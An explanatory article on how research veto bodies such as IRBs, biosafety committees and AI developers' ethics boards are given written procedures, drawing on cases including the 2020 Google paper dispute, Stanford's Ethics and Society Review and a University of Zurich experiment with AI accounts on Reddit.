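# Written procedures for bodies that can veto research: how a veto is started, reviewed, decided and recorded

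## What a research veto body is and why its procedure is written down

A research veto body, or board, is a group with written authority to stop research from starting, continuing or being published. Universities and hospitals have had such boards for decades as ethics committees for human and animal studies, and companies that develop artificial intelligence have begun to set up their own. A board's decision to stop a project, called a veto, binds the proponent (the researcher or team whose project is under review) until the board or an appeal lifts it. A provisional hold is a shorter stop that one person or a few can order and that lasts only until the board can meet. Boards err when they stop acceptable research (a false stop) or let through research that they should have stopped (a missed danger).

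An advisory panel's opinion is not binding, so an executive may reject it. A journal's peer reviewers can keep a paper out of that journal, but the authors may submit it to another, whereas an employer's veto on publication closes every outlet. Regulators can forbid research outright, but they draw that power from statute, stand outside the institution and write general rules for a whole field. A board with a veto usually sits inside the institution, or works for it under contract, and rules on one project at a time. These distinctions are less clear in practice, and a company can use the term "peer review" for a process that works as a veto.

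### The main kinds of board

The institutional review board, or IRB, is the US committee that must approve research on human subjects. Most other countries call it a research ethics committee. Its powers come from the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human-subjects research (45 CFR 46), and from parallel Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations for trials of drugs and medical devices. An IRB can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and can later suspend or end its approval.

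The institutional animal care and use committee does similar work for research on animals. Its members include a veterinarian and at least one person with no other tie to the institution. The committee reviews proposed experiments, inspects the animal quarters every six months, and may suspend an experiment that departs from the plan it approved.

Institutional biosafety committees review work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material and, at many institutions, with dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, requires a committee at any institution where it supports such genetic work. The committee mainly reviews containment, meaning whether the laboratory, equipment and staff training match the organism's hazard.

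A data monitoring committee watches a clinical trial while it runs. Its members can see results by treatment group, which the investigators and patients normally cannot, so the committee may notice early that one group is faring much worse. In most trials the committee can only recommend stopping, and the sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, decides. It is therefore strictly an advisory panel, but it is still a useful model for a veto body because its written charter often sets out in advance, in statistical terms, what evidence would justify stopping.

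The safety committees of AI developers are the newest of these bodies and vary the most. They are based mostly on company policy, and what they are allowed to stop differs between firms. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, mentions a similar early body, the Advanced Technology Review Council, an internal panel that Google added after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract.

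### What a procedure has to settle

Whatever the field, a written procedure for a veto has to fix five things:

- Who may start a veto: whether any employee can bring a project before the board or only certain officials, and who can order a provisional hold in the meantime.
- What evidence the board reviews: which documents the proponent supplies, who reads them in full, and when the board calls in outside experts.
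- How members deliberate: how many must be present for the meeting's decisions to count (the quorum), whether the proponent may speak, and when a conflict of interest obliges a member to withdraw (recusal).
- How they decide: which outcomes are open to them, how many votes each one needs, and whether anyone above the board can go ahead despite a veto.
- What the record contains: the decision, the reasons, any disagreement among members, and who may read it all afterwards.

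A written procedure needs more than a heading for each of these. AAHRPP, a US body that accredits human-research programmes, distinguishes in its manual, *Use of the Evaluation Instrument for Accreditation*, between a policy, which sets a goal, and a procedure, which is the method of reaching it. A procedure should explain how the organisation interprets the key regulatory terms, what people do, which person or office (by title) is responsible, and when each action happens. By that test, "the board will promptly halt dangerous research" is a policy. To make it a procedure, the drafter would have to define "dangerous", name the office that sends the stop order, and replace "promptly" with a number of hours.

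### The federal duty and the federal guidance

In the United States, the Common Rule and the FDA's regulations require IRBs to follow written procedures for four groups of tasks. The first is reviewing research, initially and periodically afterwards, and reporting the findings to the investigator and the institution. The second is deciding which projects need review more than once a year, and which need someone other than the investigator to confirm that nothing material has changed. The third is ensuring that investigators report proposed changes and wait for approval before making them, except to remove an apparent immediate hazard to subjects. The fourth is ensuring that unanticipated problems, serious or continuing noncompliance, and any suspension or termination of approval are promptly reported to the board, institutional officials and the government. An institution could therefore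 be in breach even when its board was right to suspend a study, if it had no written procedure for reporting the suspension.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the FDA published joint guidance on this duty in May 2018 and reissued it in 2025 with a revised item on membership. The guidance cites the Common Rule by its numbering from before the 2018 revision, but HHS states that the guidance still reflects its general thinking. The revised rule keeps the duty, now in section 46.108. The guidance is not binding by itself. In FDA's *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Written Procedures* (2025), "must" marks a regulatory requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

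Most of the guidance is a checklist of 55 items, the first 25 of which fall under the legal requirements. For a meeting of the full board, these include the documents members receive, the use of a primary reviewer (a member assigned to read the whole file and present it to the others), the range of possible decisions, and what happens if the meeting loses its quorum. For a refusal, the procedure should cover how the board gives its reasons and how the investigator can respond. For a suspension, it should describe the circumstances that might justify one and what happens to people already enrolled in the study. The remaining 30 items are topics that an institution "may consider", including who maintains the procedures, what happens if people ignore them, and how independent the board is. Independence is an odd topic to make optional, since a veto is of little use if the proponent's superiors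 can pressure the people who cast it. AAHRPP, by contrast, requires written policies that let the board function independently of the rest of the organisation.

HHS and the FDA say that, in their experience, some boards write procedures that simply restate the regulations, which generally leaves out too much about how the board operates. They want enough detail for members and staff to carry out their duties consistently, with tasks assigned to job titles so that the text stays accurate when personnel change. In a 2016 draft of the guidance, HHS also said that step-by-step detail helps regulators understand how a board works. Both agencies believe that clear procedures, if boards follow them, make it more likely that subjects' rights and welfare will be protected, but they cite no study for this.

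### The Google paper dispute of 2020

Google had some written rules for reviewing its researchers' papers in 2020, and a dispute that year exposed gaps in them. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. The paper discussed the risks of large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), these risks included the energy that training consumes, biases in data sets too large to document, and fluent text that misleads people. Google was already using such models in its search engine. In November a manager told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names, and by 2 December she no longer worked there. Google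 maintains that she resigned, but Gebru says the company fired her.

The two sides roughly agree on when the authors asked for review but disagree about what that means. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, wrote in an email to staff that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, that Google required two weeks, and that the paper was approved and sent to the conference before reviewers could respond. He did not say who had approved it. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces his email and one from Gebru. Vice, drawing on a letter from the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change, reported that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and that it was approved the next day. According to data the group cited, most past reviews took place right before the deadline, and 41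 percent took place after it. Those figures come from Gebru's supporters, but if they are right, Google did not normally enforce the two-week rule. Gebru wrote in her email that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that in two months she heard nothing from them except requests for updates.

The order to retract came about six weeks after the approval. Gebru wrote that a meeting appeared on her calendar about two and a half hours before it began and that no one would tell her the subject. She wrote that her manager's manager, Megan Kacholia, then told her "it has been decided". The second point in dispute is who made the decision. Dean said that a "cross functional team" reviewed the paper in the regular way and that he and Kacholia then made the final decision together. Gebru recalled Kacholia speaking of product leaders and others inside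 the company. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), she described a group of unknown people who had the power to shut down research through a process she had never seen. Six months later, Simonite still found it unclear exactly who had made the decision, or why.

Kacholia sent Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru without giving her a copy. Simonite reports, from Gebru's recollection and notes, that the document contained no specific edits, but did contain complaints that the authors treated topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and a claim that Google had engineered its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems. Dean's stated reason was narrower. He said the authors had ignored newer research on making large models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review, which obtained a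 draft, counted 128 references and found that the authors mentioned several such efforts but argued that they were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean responded that Google aimed to match the rigour of peer-reviewed journals.

Dean's objections to the paper's content may have been valid. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) quotes him objecting to environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", a criticism that Gebru rejected. An error of that size would be a fair reason to demand a correction, but the authors could not address or dispute objections they were not allowed to read. Gebru sent a six-page reply asking what she should change, and Kacholia wrote back asking her to confirm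 the retraction. Gebru then offered to take her name off the paper if Google would say who had reviewed it and how, and would set up a more transparent process for future work. Google refused. It told Simonite that managers had been less open because they feared she would spread the feedback inside the company. That fear might justify keeping the reviewers anonymous, as journals commonly do, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the written reasons, which journals normally send to authors. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

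Google did have a written policy on sensitive topics. Reuters reported, in Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), that Google told researchers on internal webpages to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing any of dozens of listed subjects. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through this review. In their published accounts, neither side cited a rule on who could reopen an approved paper, on what grounds, or where the authors could appeal. Without a standard to compare her case against, there was also no good way to settle Gebru's most serious charge, that Google treated her differently because she is Black. In February 2021 Dean told staff that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the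 rules.

### How much to write down

The most common complaint about detailed procedure is that it causes delay. Dean said in the middle of the dispute that "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome". In an example from the same month, reported by Insurance Journal, a Google employee called the review of a paper on language models leaking personal data a "long-haul", with more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. Such delay is a real drawback, but it comes from review itself, and it is not clear that fewer written rules would have reduced it. Written rules can also limit delay by setting a deadline for reviewers.

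I find no such easy answer to the worry about box-ticking.

Written rules cover the dangers that their drafters foresaw, so a reviewer can complete every item on a checklist and still miss a danger that is not on it. Google's list of sensitive topics included insurance, home security and the oil industry. A list like that flags a harmless study of home insurance and passes a hazardous study on an unlisted subject. HHS and the FDA complain of procedures that merely restate the regulations, which suggests that some boards write them just to have them on file. The agencies do not say whether any research subject was harmed as a result.

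People can also use written review to disguise interference. BusinessLIVE reports that Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the paper on leaking data, protested to hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". Google denied trying to control the tone and said the lawyers had found legal terms used inaccurately.

However, nobody can check or appeal unwritten discretion. An outsider needs a standard to check a decision against, and a proponent who wants to appeal needs the reasons for the decision and someone to send the appeal to. Gebru had neither, and titled her six-page reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". A written rule that people routinely ignore, like the two-week rule, can leave just as much discretion, because a manager can invoke it against any unwelcome paper. AAHRPP therefore expects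 procedures to reflect actual practice.

A written procedure does not have to be long. AAHRPP prescribes no format and accepts that an application form and a reviewer's evaluation sheet can sometimes replace a separate procedure. HHS lets the institution choose the format and amount of detail, and offers its checklist as a drafting aid rather than a test of compliance. A short document can specify who acts, by when and on what evidence, and let the body's members judge whether a particular risk is acceptable.

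## Powers, scope and membership

A board's charter must state what the board may decide before the rest of the procedure can have any force. Section 46.109(a) of the Common Rule, as it appears in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, lets an IRB approve, require modifications in, or disapprove "all research activities covered by this policy". An institution therefore cannot reserve an urgent or prestigious project for its own officials to approve.

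Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, list outright rejection as a rare outcome of IRB review, so the power to require modifications probably matters more from day to day. This power is a conditional veto, because the research may not start until the proponent complies. Without it, a board must either approve a useful but flawed project as it stands or reject it. A charter under which the board "may approve or reject projects and may offer comments" does not grant this power, because nobody has to act on a comment.

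Under section 46.113, an IRB can suspend or end its approval of ongoing research on the ground that the investigators are not following the board's requirements, or that the research has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects. Neither ground covers a study that follows its plan and has hurt nobody but now looks more dangerous than it did at approval. The IRB can take up such a study at its continuing review, which normally happens at least once a year for research that needs the full board. A year is too long to wait when a training run lasts a few months, so an AI developer's charter would need to name new evidence of danger as a separate ground for stopping.

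The Common Rule also makes low-risk research easier to approve than to refuse. Under expedited review, the chair or an experienced member can approve it alone, but only the full board can disapprove it.

### The one-way veto

Under section 46.112, an institution's officials may review and disapprove research that an IRB has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB." eCFR's *Review by institution* shows the same clause in the FDA's regulations for drug and device trials as of mid-2026.

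The table compares this arrangement with a board that only gives advice.

| Board | Officials | Result under 46.112 | Result if the board only advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approve | Research goes ahead | Research goes ahead |
| Approves | Refuse | Research stops | Research stops |
| Refuses | Approve | Research stops | Research goes ahead |
| Refuses | Refuse | Research stops | Research stops |

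The two systems differ only when the board refuses a study and the officials want to proceed. A veto is needed only in that situation, so the core of a binding veto is that officials cannot override a refusal, though they can override an approval. If an executive may approve what the board has refused, the board is an advisory panel, even if its charter calls it independent and its decisions final. The officials lose little under this rule. They can still stop approved research because of its cost, its legal exposure or a danger that the board overlooked, and an investigator cannot use the board's approval to force the institution to host a study.

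Requiring two approvals stops more acceptable projects but lets fewer dangerous ones through. Suppose, with invented figures, that the board and the officials each wrongly refuse 10 percent of acceptable projects and wrongly pass 30 percent of dangerous ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Requiring both approvals would then stop 19 percent of acceptable projects (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) and let through 9 percent of dangerous ones (0.3 × 0.3). In practice both effects will be smaller, because the board and the officials read much the same file and will make some of the same mistakes. A second approval makes sense where a missed danger would do serious or irreversible harm and a wrongful refusal would mostly waste time and money. It makes less sense for research whose delay also leads to deaths, such as a trial of a promising drug.

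Officials can also get around a veto without overruling it. They can replace the members who cast it, and the Common Rule does not specify who appoints or removes IRB members. They can also decide that the project is outside the board's scope. Under section 46.101, the head of the federal department concerned makes the final judgement on whether the rule covers an activity, and may waive some or all of its provisions for particular research, normally with advance public notice. A drafter who copies the one-way veto therefore has to write the scope and membership clauses just as carefully.

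### Scope and the harms that IRBs leave out

The Common Rule applies to human-subjects research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A human subject is a living person from whom an investigator gets information or biological samples through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. A company that trains a language model with its own money usually falls outside the rule, and university work on AI often does too. Bernstein and colleagues report that IRBs such as Stanford University's do not regard a study as human-subjects research if its topic is an algorithm, and that many IRBs decline to review such work.

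Even where an IRB has jurisdiction, section 46.111(a)(2) limits what it may weigh. The board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. It should not count as risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule gives effects on public policy as an example.

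This makes the comparison lopsided. Take a study in which volunteers read political messages written by a language model and report whether they changed their minds. The IRB would consider the volunteers' privacy and any distress, and it could count the scientific value of the results in the study's favour. It would not consider the possibility that a propagandist uses those results to write better messages. Most of the harms people fear from AI research likewise reach people who never took part in the study, often years later and through someone else's product. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) similarly argues that the usual forms of research governance often fail to address the risks of AI and data science.

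There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. *Ethics & Society Review*, by the organisers of a Stanford University review, concedes that almost any finding could harm someone eventually and calls the worry about IRB overreach "not unreasonable". A board with authority over all long-range effects could block a study of policing or immigration because its members disliked the policies that might follow. Members who know clinical research also have no special skill in forecasting how a technology will spread. *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*, a post published by PRIM&R, a US association for people who work in research ethics, nevertheless suggests that it might be time to revisit the framework.

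An institution can consider a wider range of harms without waiting for a change in the federal rule. Bernstein and colleagues cite the Microsoft Research Ethics Review Program, which dates from 2013 and considers a wider range of people who may be harmed. A new board outside the Common Rule can do the same, but its charter should say so explicitly, because members recruited from an IRB may otherwise keep applying the Common Rule's limit.

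### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford set up a separate panel to review harms to society. Most AI work at the university required no IRB approval, so the panel's organisers used funding to make researchers take part. In spring 2020 they began a pilot with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which runs grant competitions for the university's researchers. HAI agreed not to release a grant until the applicants had completed the Ethics and Society Review (ESR).

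Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal. It describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then gives general principles for reducing those risks and the design decisions that apply them. The organisers added the part on mitigation after early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely. HAI first judges the proposals on merit and forwards only those it wants to fund.

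At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from its general field and one with a complementary background. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The chairs use the ratings, which applicants never see, to choose the hardest cases for joint discussion. The panel then either recommends a project for funding or asks the researchers to respond. From that point the chairs handle the correspondence, and the panellists' first comments go out anonymously, because the panel and the applicants are colleagues.

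One seed grant was for a noninvasive sensor to detect stress at work. The applicants recognized that employers and repressive governments might misuse it, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, they explained how they would protect the study's data but did not address what should happen once a company sold the technology. They eventually agreed to describe the privacy features, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this as appropriate to the level of risk, although the commitment does not restrict an employer who later buys the sensor. The panel obtained firmer commitments from a larger project on AI tutors, whose team agreed to design its systems on the assumption that a teacher is in the room and to test whether they worked for diverse groups of students.

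In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, three of them more than once, and eventually supported all 41. Of the 35 lead researchers on seed grants, 23 answered a survey, and 58 percent of those said the review had influenced their project's design (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 77 percent). All 23 were willing to go through it again. These answers suggest that the burden on researchers was acceptable, but they are little evidence that the review prevented harm. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and they note that a few applicants had chosen the grant programme because of the review. Nobody compared the finished projects with similar ones that had not been reviewed.

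By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was the most common risk, coming up in 80 percent of HAI's projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61 percent and worsening inequality in 60 percent. In one case, researchers planning an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They consulted policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the panel for more help. HAI still required the review in its 2026 grant round.

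The ESR panel can require researchers to discuss their project with it and can delay their grant, but it cannot veto the grant. HAI releases the money only after the process is complete. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, the panel can only recommend against funding, and HAI makes the final decision. Stanford HAI's call for proposals, *2026 Seed Grants*, lists the panel's recommendations as one of seven selection criteria. The panel supported every project in its first year, so that year does not show what HAI would do after a negative recommendation. A researcher with other funding could also go ahead without HAI.

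Other institutions have placed a similar check at different points. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme reviewed the ethics of every proposal in line for funding, and *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* describes a screening stage with at least two outside experts. AI conferences review ethics when researchers submit a finished paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others on conditions. A check at that stage can prevent a dangerous method from being published, but the experiment has already taken place. Bernstein and colleagues prefer the funding stage because researchers have not yet settled on their data, models and partners. They suggest that a company could attach the same condition to hiring staff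 or interns. An AI developer could also attach it to access to computing power.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

At the University of Zurich, an ethics committee had no comparable power over a study it had doubts about. Researchers there wanted to measure how well language models change people's minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025 (Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025), they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted 1,783 comments (The Decoder, *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*).

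Neither the users, the forum's moderators nor Reddit knew about the experiment. Some of the accounts claimed to be rape survivors, or Black people who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers used a separate AI system to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Their instructions to that system falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

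The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not tell the participants. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said that the experiment violated both the site's user agreement and the forum's own rules. A university spokesperson said that the committee's assessments were recommendations, "not legally binding", and that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project.

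The university first told the moderators that the project yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university also stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning. After the public outcry in late April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish. The university announced an investigation. The committee said it intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand, but neither change would make its opinion binding.

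A clause like 46.109(a) would have let the committee turn its three pieces of advice into conditions that the researchers had to meet before the experiment could lawfully begin. It is less certain that this power would have protected the users. The researchers could have answered the advice to inform people "as much as possible" by saying that telling them anything would spoil the experiment. The Common Rule also lets an IRB waive informed consent if the research involves no more than minimal risk and meets certain other conditions, and the university thought the risks minimal. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist who sits on Switzerland's national advisory commission, took a stricter view, saying in Horizons that researchers must tell participants about potential risks even when these are low. The advice on the platform's rules would have made the best binding condition, because the committee could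 have checked it by asking for the moderators' written permission.

### Inside or outside the organisation

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier give the most detailed account of how to set up such a body in an AI company. They set out the options for each design choice and argue from principle and from a handful of existing boards. They do not measure which designs work better, and they warn that most choices depend on the company.

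The basic choice is between an internal board of employees and an external board that is a separate legal entity with a contract. Employees know the company and can get information more easily, but they depend on it for their careers, and senior management can disband an internal board at any time. An external board is more independent, and the contract can make its decisions legally binding, with penalties if the company disregards them. Even then, the company could still go ahead, and the worst legal consequence would be liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a strong commitment. They add that outsiders may take longer to get information and to understand how the company works.

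At the time, they found only one board in the industry that could make decisions that bind its company. This was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram and has no role in research. Meta funds a trust, which funds a company that contracts with the board's members.

Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. An internal IRB can bind its institution, but only because federal regulation gives it that power. An AI developer's internal board has no such power unless a law provides it, and the directors who wrote the board's charter can normally rewrite it. A drafter can make the charter harder to rewrite by requiring advance notice of any change and barring changes that affect a project already under review.

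### Size, expertise and outsiders

An IRB must have at least five members of varied backgrounds. They must include at least one person who works mainly in a scientific field, one who works mainly in a nonscientific field, and one who has no other tie to the institution, personally or through close family. If the board regularly reviews research on children, prisoners or other vulnerable people, the institution must consider adding someone who has worked with them.

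These minimums give the outsider little power. A five-member IRB may consist of four employees and one outsider, whom the employees can always outvote, and the quorum rule requires a nonscientist at the meeting but not the outsider. The outsider can still ask questions that a colleague would find awkward and put a disagreement on the record. If outsiders are there to resist pressure from the institution, the charter should require more than one and require some of them to be present.

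The corporate boards that Schuett and colleagues surveyed were larger. Meta's Oversight Board had 22 members, Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee had 20, and an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had 11. Larger boards can take more cases and hold a wider range of views, while smaller ones discuss and agree more easily. A conflict of interest also does more damage on a small board because each member has a larger share of the vote. Schuett and colleagues suggest adding members as the workload grows.

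They expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal knowledge, and they favour a diverse membership because it makes the board more likely to notice unfamiliar risks. Senior people know more, and executives are more likely to listen to them, which matters most when the board can only advise. But senior people are harder to recruit, and junior people often do the actual work. Famous members bring publicity, which may benefit the company more than the people the board should protect.

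Members of Stanford's panel came from fields including anthropology, philosophy, medicine and computer science. They disagreed about how readily to recommend rejection and whether a flaw in a study's method was an ethical matter. A sociologist might say it was, because bad findings can lead to bad policy. A new board will face the same disagreement and can save time by stating in its charter whether it will review scientific quality. Google's managers and researchers had not agreed on this in 2020, when the company faulted the literature review in Timnit Gebru's paper.

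### Appointment, removal and pay

The company's directors can appoint the first members themselves or set up a formation committee to do it. Schuett and colleagues lean towards a committee, because the task needs time and expertise and because early mistakes can destroy a board. Google announced an external AI advisory council in 2019. The selection of two of its members provoked petitions from staff, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it.

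For later vacancies, the board can choose its own new members or leave the choice to the directors. Letting the board choose protects its independence, because directors who filled each vacancy could gradually change its direction. But a board that chooses its own members answers to nobody and may come to consist of people who think alike. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful board needs oversight of its own and leave open how to provide it. As a compromise, directors and the public can propose candidates for the board to choose from. Meta's Oversight Board accepts suggestions from both.

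Removal rules matter even more for a body with a veto, because members may not cast an unpopular vote if they expect to lose their post for it. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. That rule is sound but incomplete, because a company can also punish a member by not renewing their term. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice, and a committee of the board itself proposes renewals. A single, longer term without renewal would remove this threat, but the board would lose experienced members.

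Members can also resign in protest, which may be the strongest sanction available to an advisory board. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. Resignations do some harm to a company's reputation, but they also remove its critics from the board.

Schuett and colleagues think that members of a board that rarely meets can work unpaid or for expenses, but that full-time members need a salary because few qualified people could otherwise take the post. Axon paid its members $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended and their travel. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. Members who are paid more can give each case more attention, but they also have more to lose if they offend whoever controls the budget. Schuett and colleagues therefore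 prefer money that reaches the board indirectly. Meta funded its trust several years in advance, which makes it harder to cut the budget in response to a particular decision.

### Consultants and conflicts of interest

No board of five or even 20 people will understand every project. Section 46.107(e) of the Common Rule lets an IRB invite people with special competence to help with a review, but they may not vote. Schuett and colleagues mention the alternative of giving an outside expert a vote on a single issue. The argument for this is that the person who understands a hazard best should have a say in the decision. The Common Rule's approach is safer for a veto, because whoever picks a voting expert could be picking the deciding vote, and a guest has none of a member's protections or duties. If a board needs the same expertise in half its cases, it should appoint a member who has it.

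Section 46.107(d) bars members from taking part in the IRB's initial or continuing review of any project in which they have a conflicting interest, except to give information that the board requests. Abstaining from the vote is not enough, because a member who argues for a project and then abstains has still influenced the outcome. The exception is useful because the conflicted member sometimes knows the work best, and the board can question that member and then ask them to leave.

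Section 46.107 does not define a conflicting interest, so the drafter has to. The clearest case is working on the project. Others are having a financial stake in its success, having a close personal relationship with the proponent, and supervising or reporting to the proponent. Bernstein and colleagues had a supervisory conflict in their own evaluation. One co-author was a dean with authority over some of the panellists and researchers, so they kept that co-author away from the data.

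Most employees of a company may own its shares and so gain from any successful product, so a rule that treated every shareholding as a conflict could leave an internal board with no members able to vote. The drafter can instead limit recusal to interests in the particular project, such as a bonus that depends on its launch or responsibility for a product that uses it. The drafter can then rely on outside members to offset the interest that all employees share. Such a rule would have mattered at Google in 2020 if, as Gebru recalled hearing, product leaders took part in the decision on her paper.

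The charter also has to name who decides whether a member has a conflict of interest. Members may not recognise their own conflicts, and a proponent may allege one to remove a sceptical member. A workable rule is that members declare their interests before each review and the chair decides disputed cases, except those about the chair, which another member decides. Alternates appointed in advance, on the same terms as full members, can then replace anyone who has a conflict, so that neither the proponent nor management chooses a replacement once the case is known.

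## Starting a veto: who may do it and what happens first

A board can stop only research it knows about. It learns of cases by five main routes, and each tends to miss cases that another would catch.

| Route | Who uses it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory submission before work starts | The proponent | Dangers visible in the plan | Later changes, and dangers that the proponent overlooks or hides |
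| A measured threshold | Whoever runs the test | Known dangers, even if nobody is worried | Dangers that the test does not measure |
| Referral by one member | Any board member | Projects headed for approval without discussion | Projects that look harmless on paper |
| A concern from staff | People close to the work | Surprises and departures from the plan | Problems that staff do not recognise or are afraid to report |
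| A complaint or request from outside | Research subjects, the public, other organisations, government | Harm beyond the institution | Work that outsiders do not know about |

### Submission before work starts

Under the Common Rule and the animal-research rules, the proponent must submit a project and cannot start the research until the board approves it. The US Department of Energy uses the opposite default for its contractors' safety programmes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006), a programme counts as approved if the department has not responded within 90 days. An overworked board can block a project by neglecting it if silence means refusal, or let a dangerous one through if silence means approval. Refusal is the better default for hazardous work, provided that the board has a deadline and the proponent can complain to someone if the board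 misses it.

Submission also depends on proponents to describe their own work accurately, and sometimes to decide whether it needs special review. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, relies heavily on this kind of self-identification. It replaced a 2024 policy on similar research and bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers experiments that aim at, produce or run a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and that could do serious harm to society. Work that could lead to one of these outcomes can receive federal money only after an independent federal body has reviewed it and confirmed that the ban does not cover it.

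Before applying for funds, the principal investigator, who leads the project, must first decide whether the work meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. If the work might meet one, the investigator and a committee at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested, the investigator and committee then write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The independent body should make its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an expedited review, which is available for declared emergencies and matters critical to national security.

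The investigator must keep checking the work after it begins. If the work may now meet the definition of dangerous research, the investigator must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. An investigator who fails to "recognize and report" such research can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The penalty therefore applies to honest mistakes as well as concealment. This gives researchers a strong reason to look for danger, but it may also lead them to halt harmless work or avoid the field. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports experts' concern that the restrictions could weaken preparation for outbreaks.

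The policy provides for checks on the investigator's answer. A designated official at the institution certifies each application, and the funding agency reviews the attestations on proposals it is considering. The independent body may also audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. It could therefore audit none, and even a random audit of the full 25 percent would miss three out of four false answers. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the new assessments as independent and "top-down". However, the policy describes no way for a laboratory technician who disagrees with the investigator's answer to reach the reviewers.

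The government is introducing this system in stages. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the independent body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to establish their committees. An earlier suspension of federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function research remains in force until the guidance and the review mechanisms are in place.

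### Measured thresholds and referrals by a member

A threshold is a test result that triggers a review or a restriction whether or not anyone is worried. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that the company would at first limit the model's most powerful capabilities in that area to trusted testers. With a rule like this, nobody has to accuse a colleague of recklessness. But the rule works only for dangers that someone knows how to measure, and only if staff run the test early enough, because a test at the end of a training run is too late to stop it.

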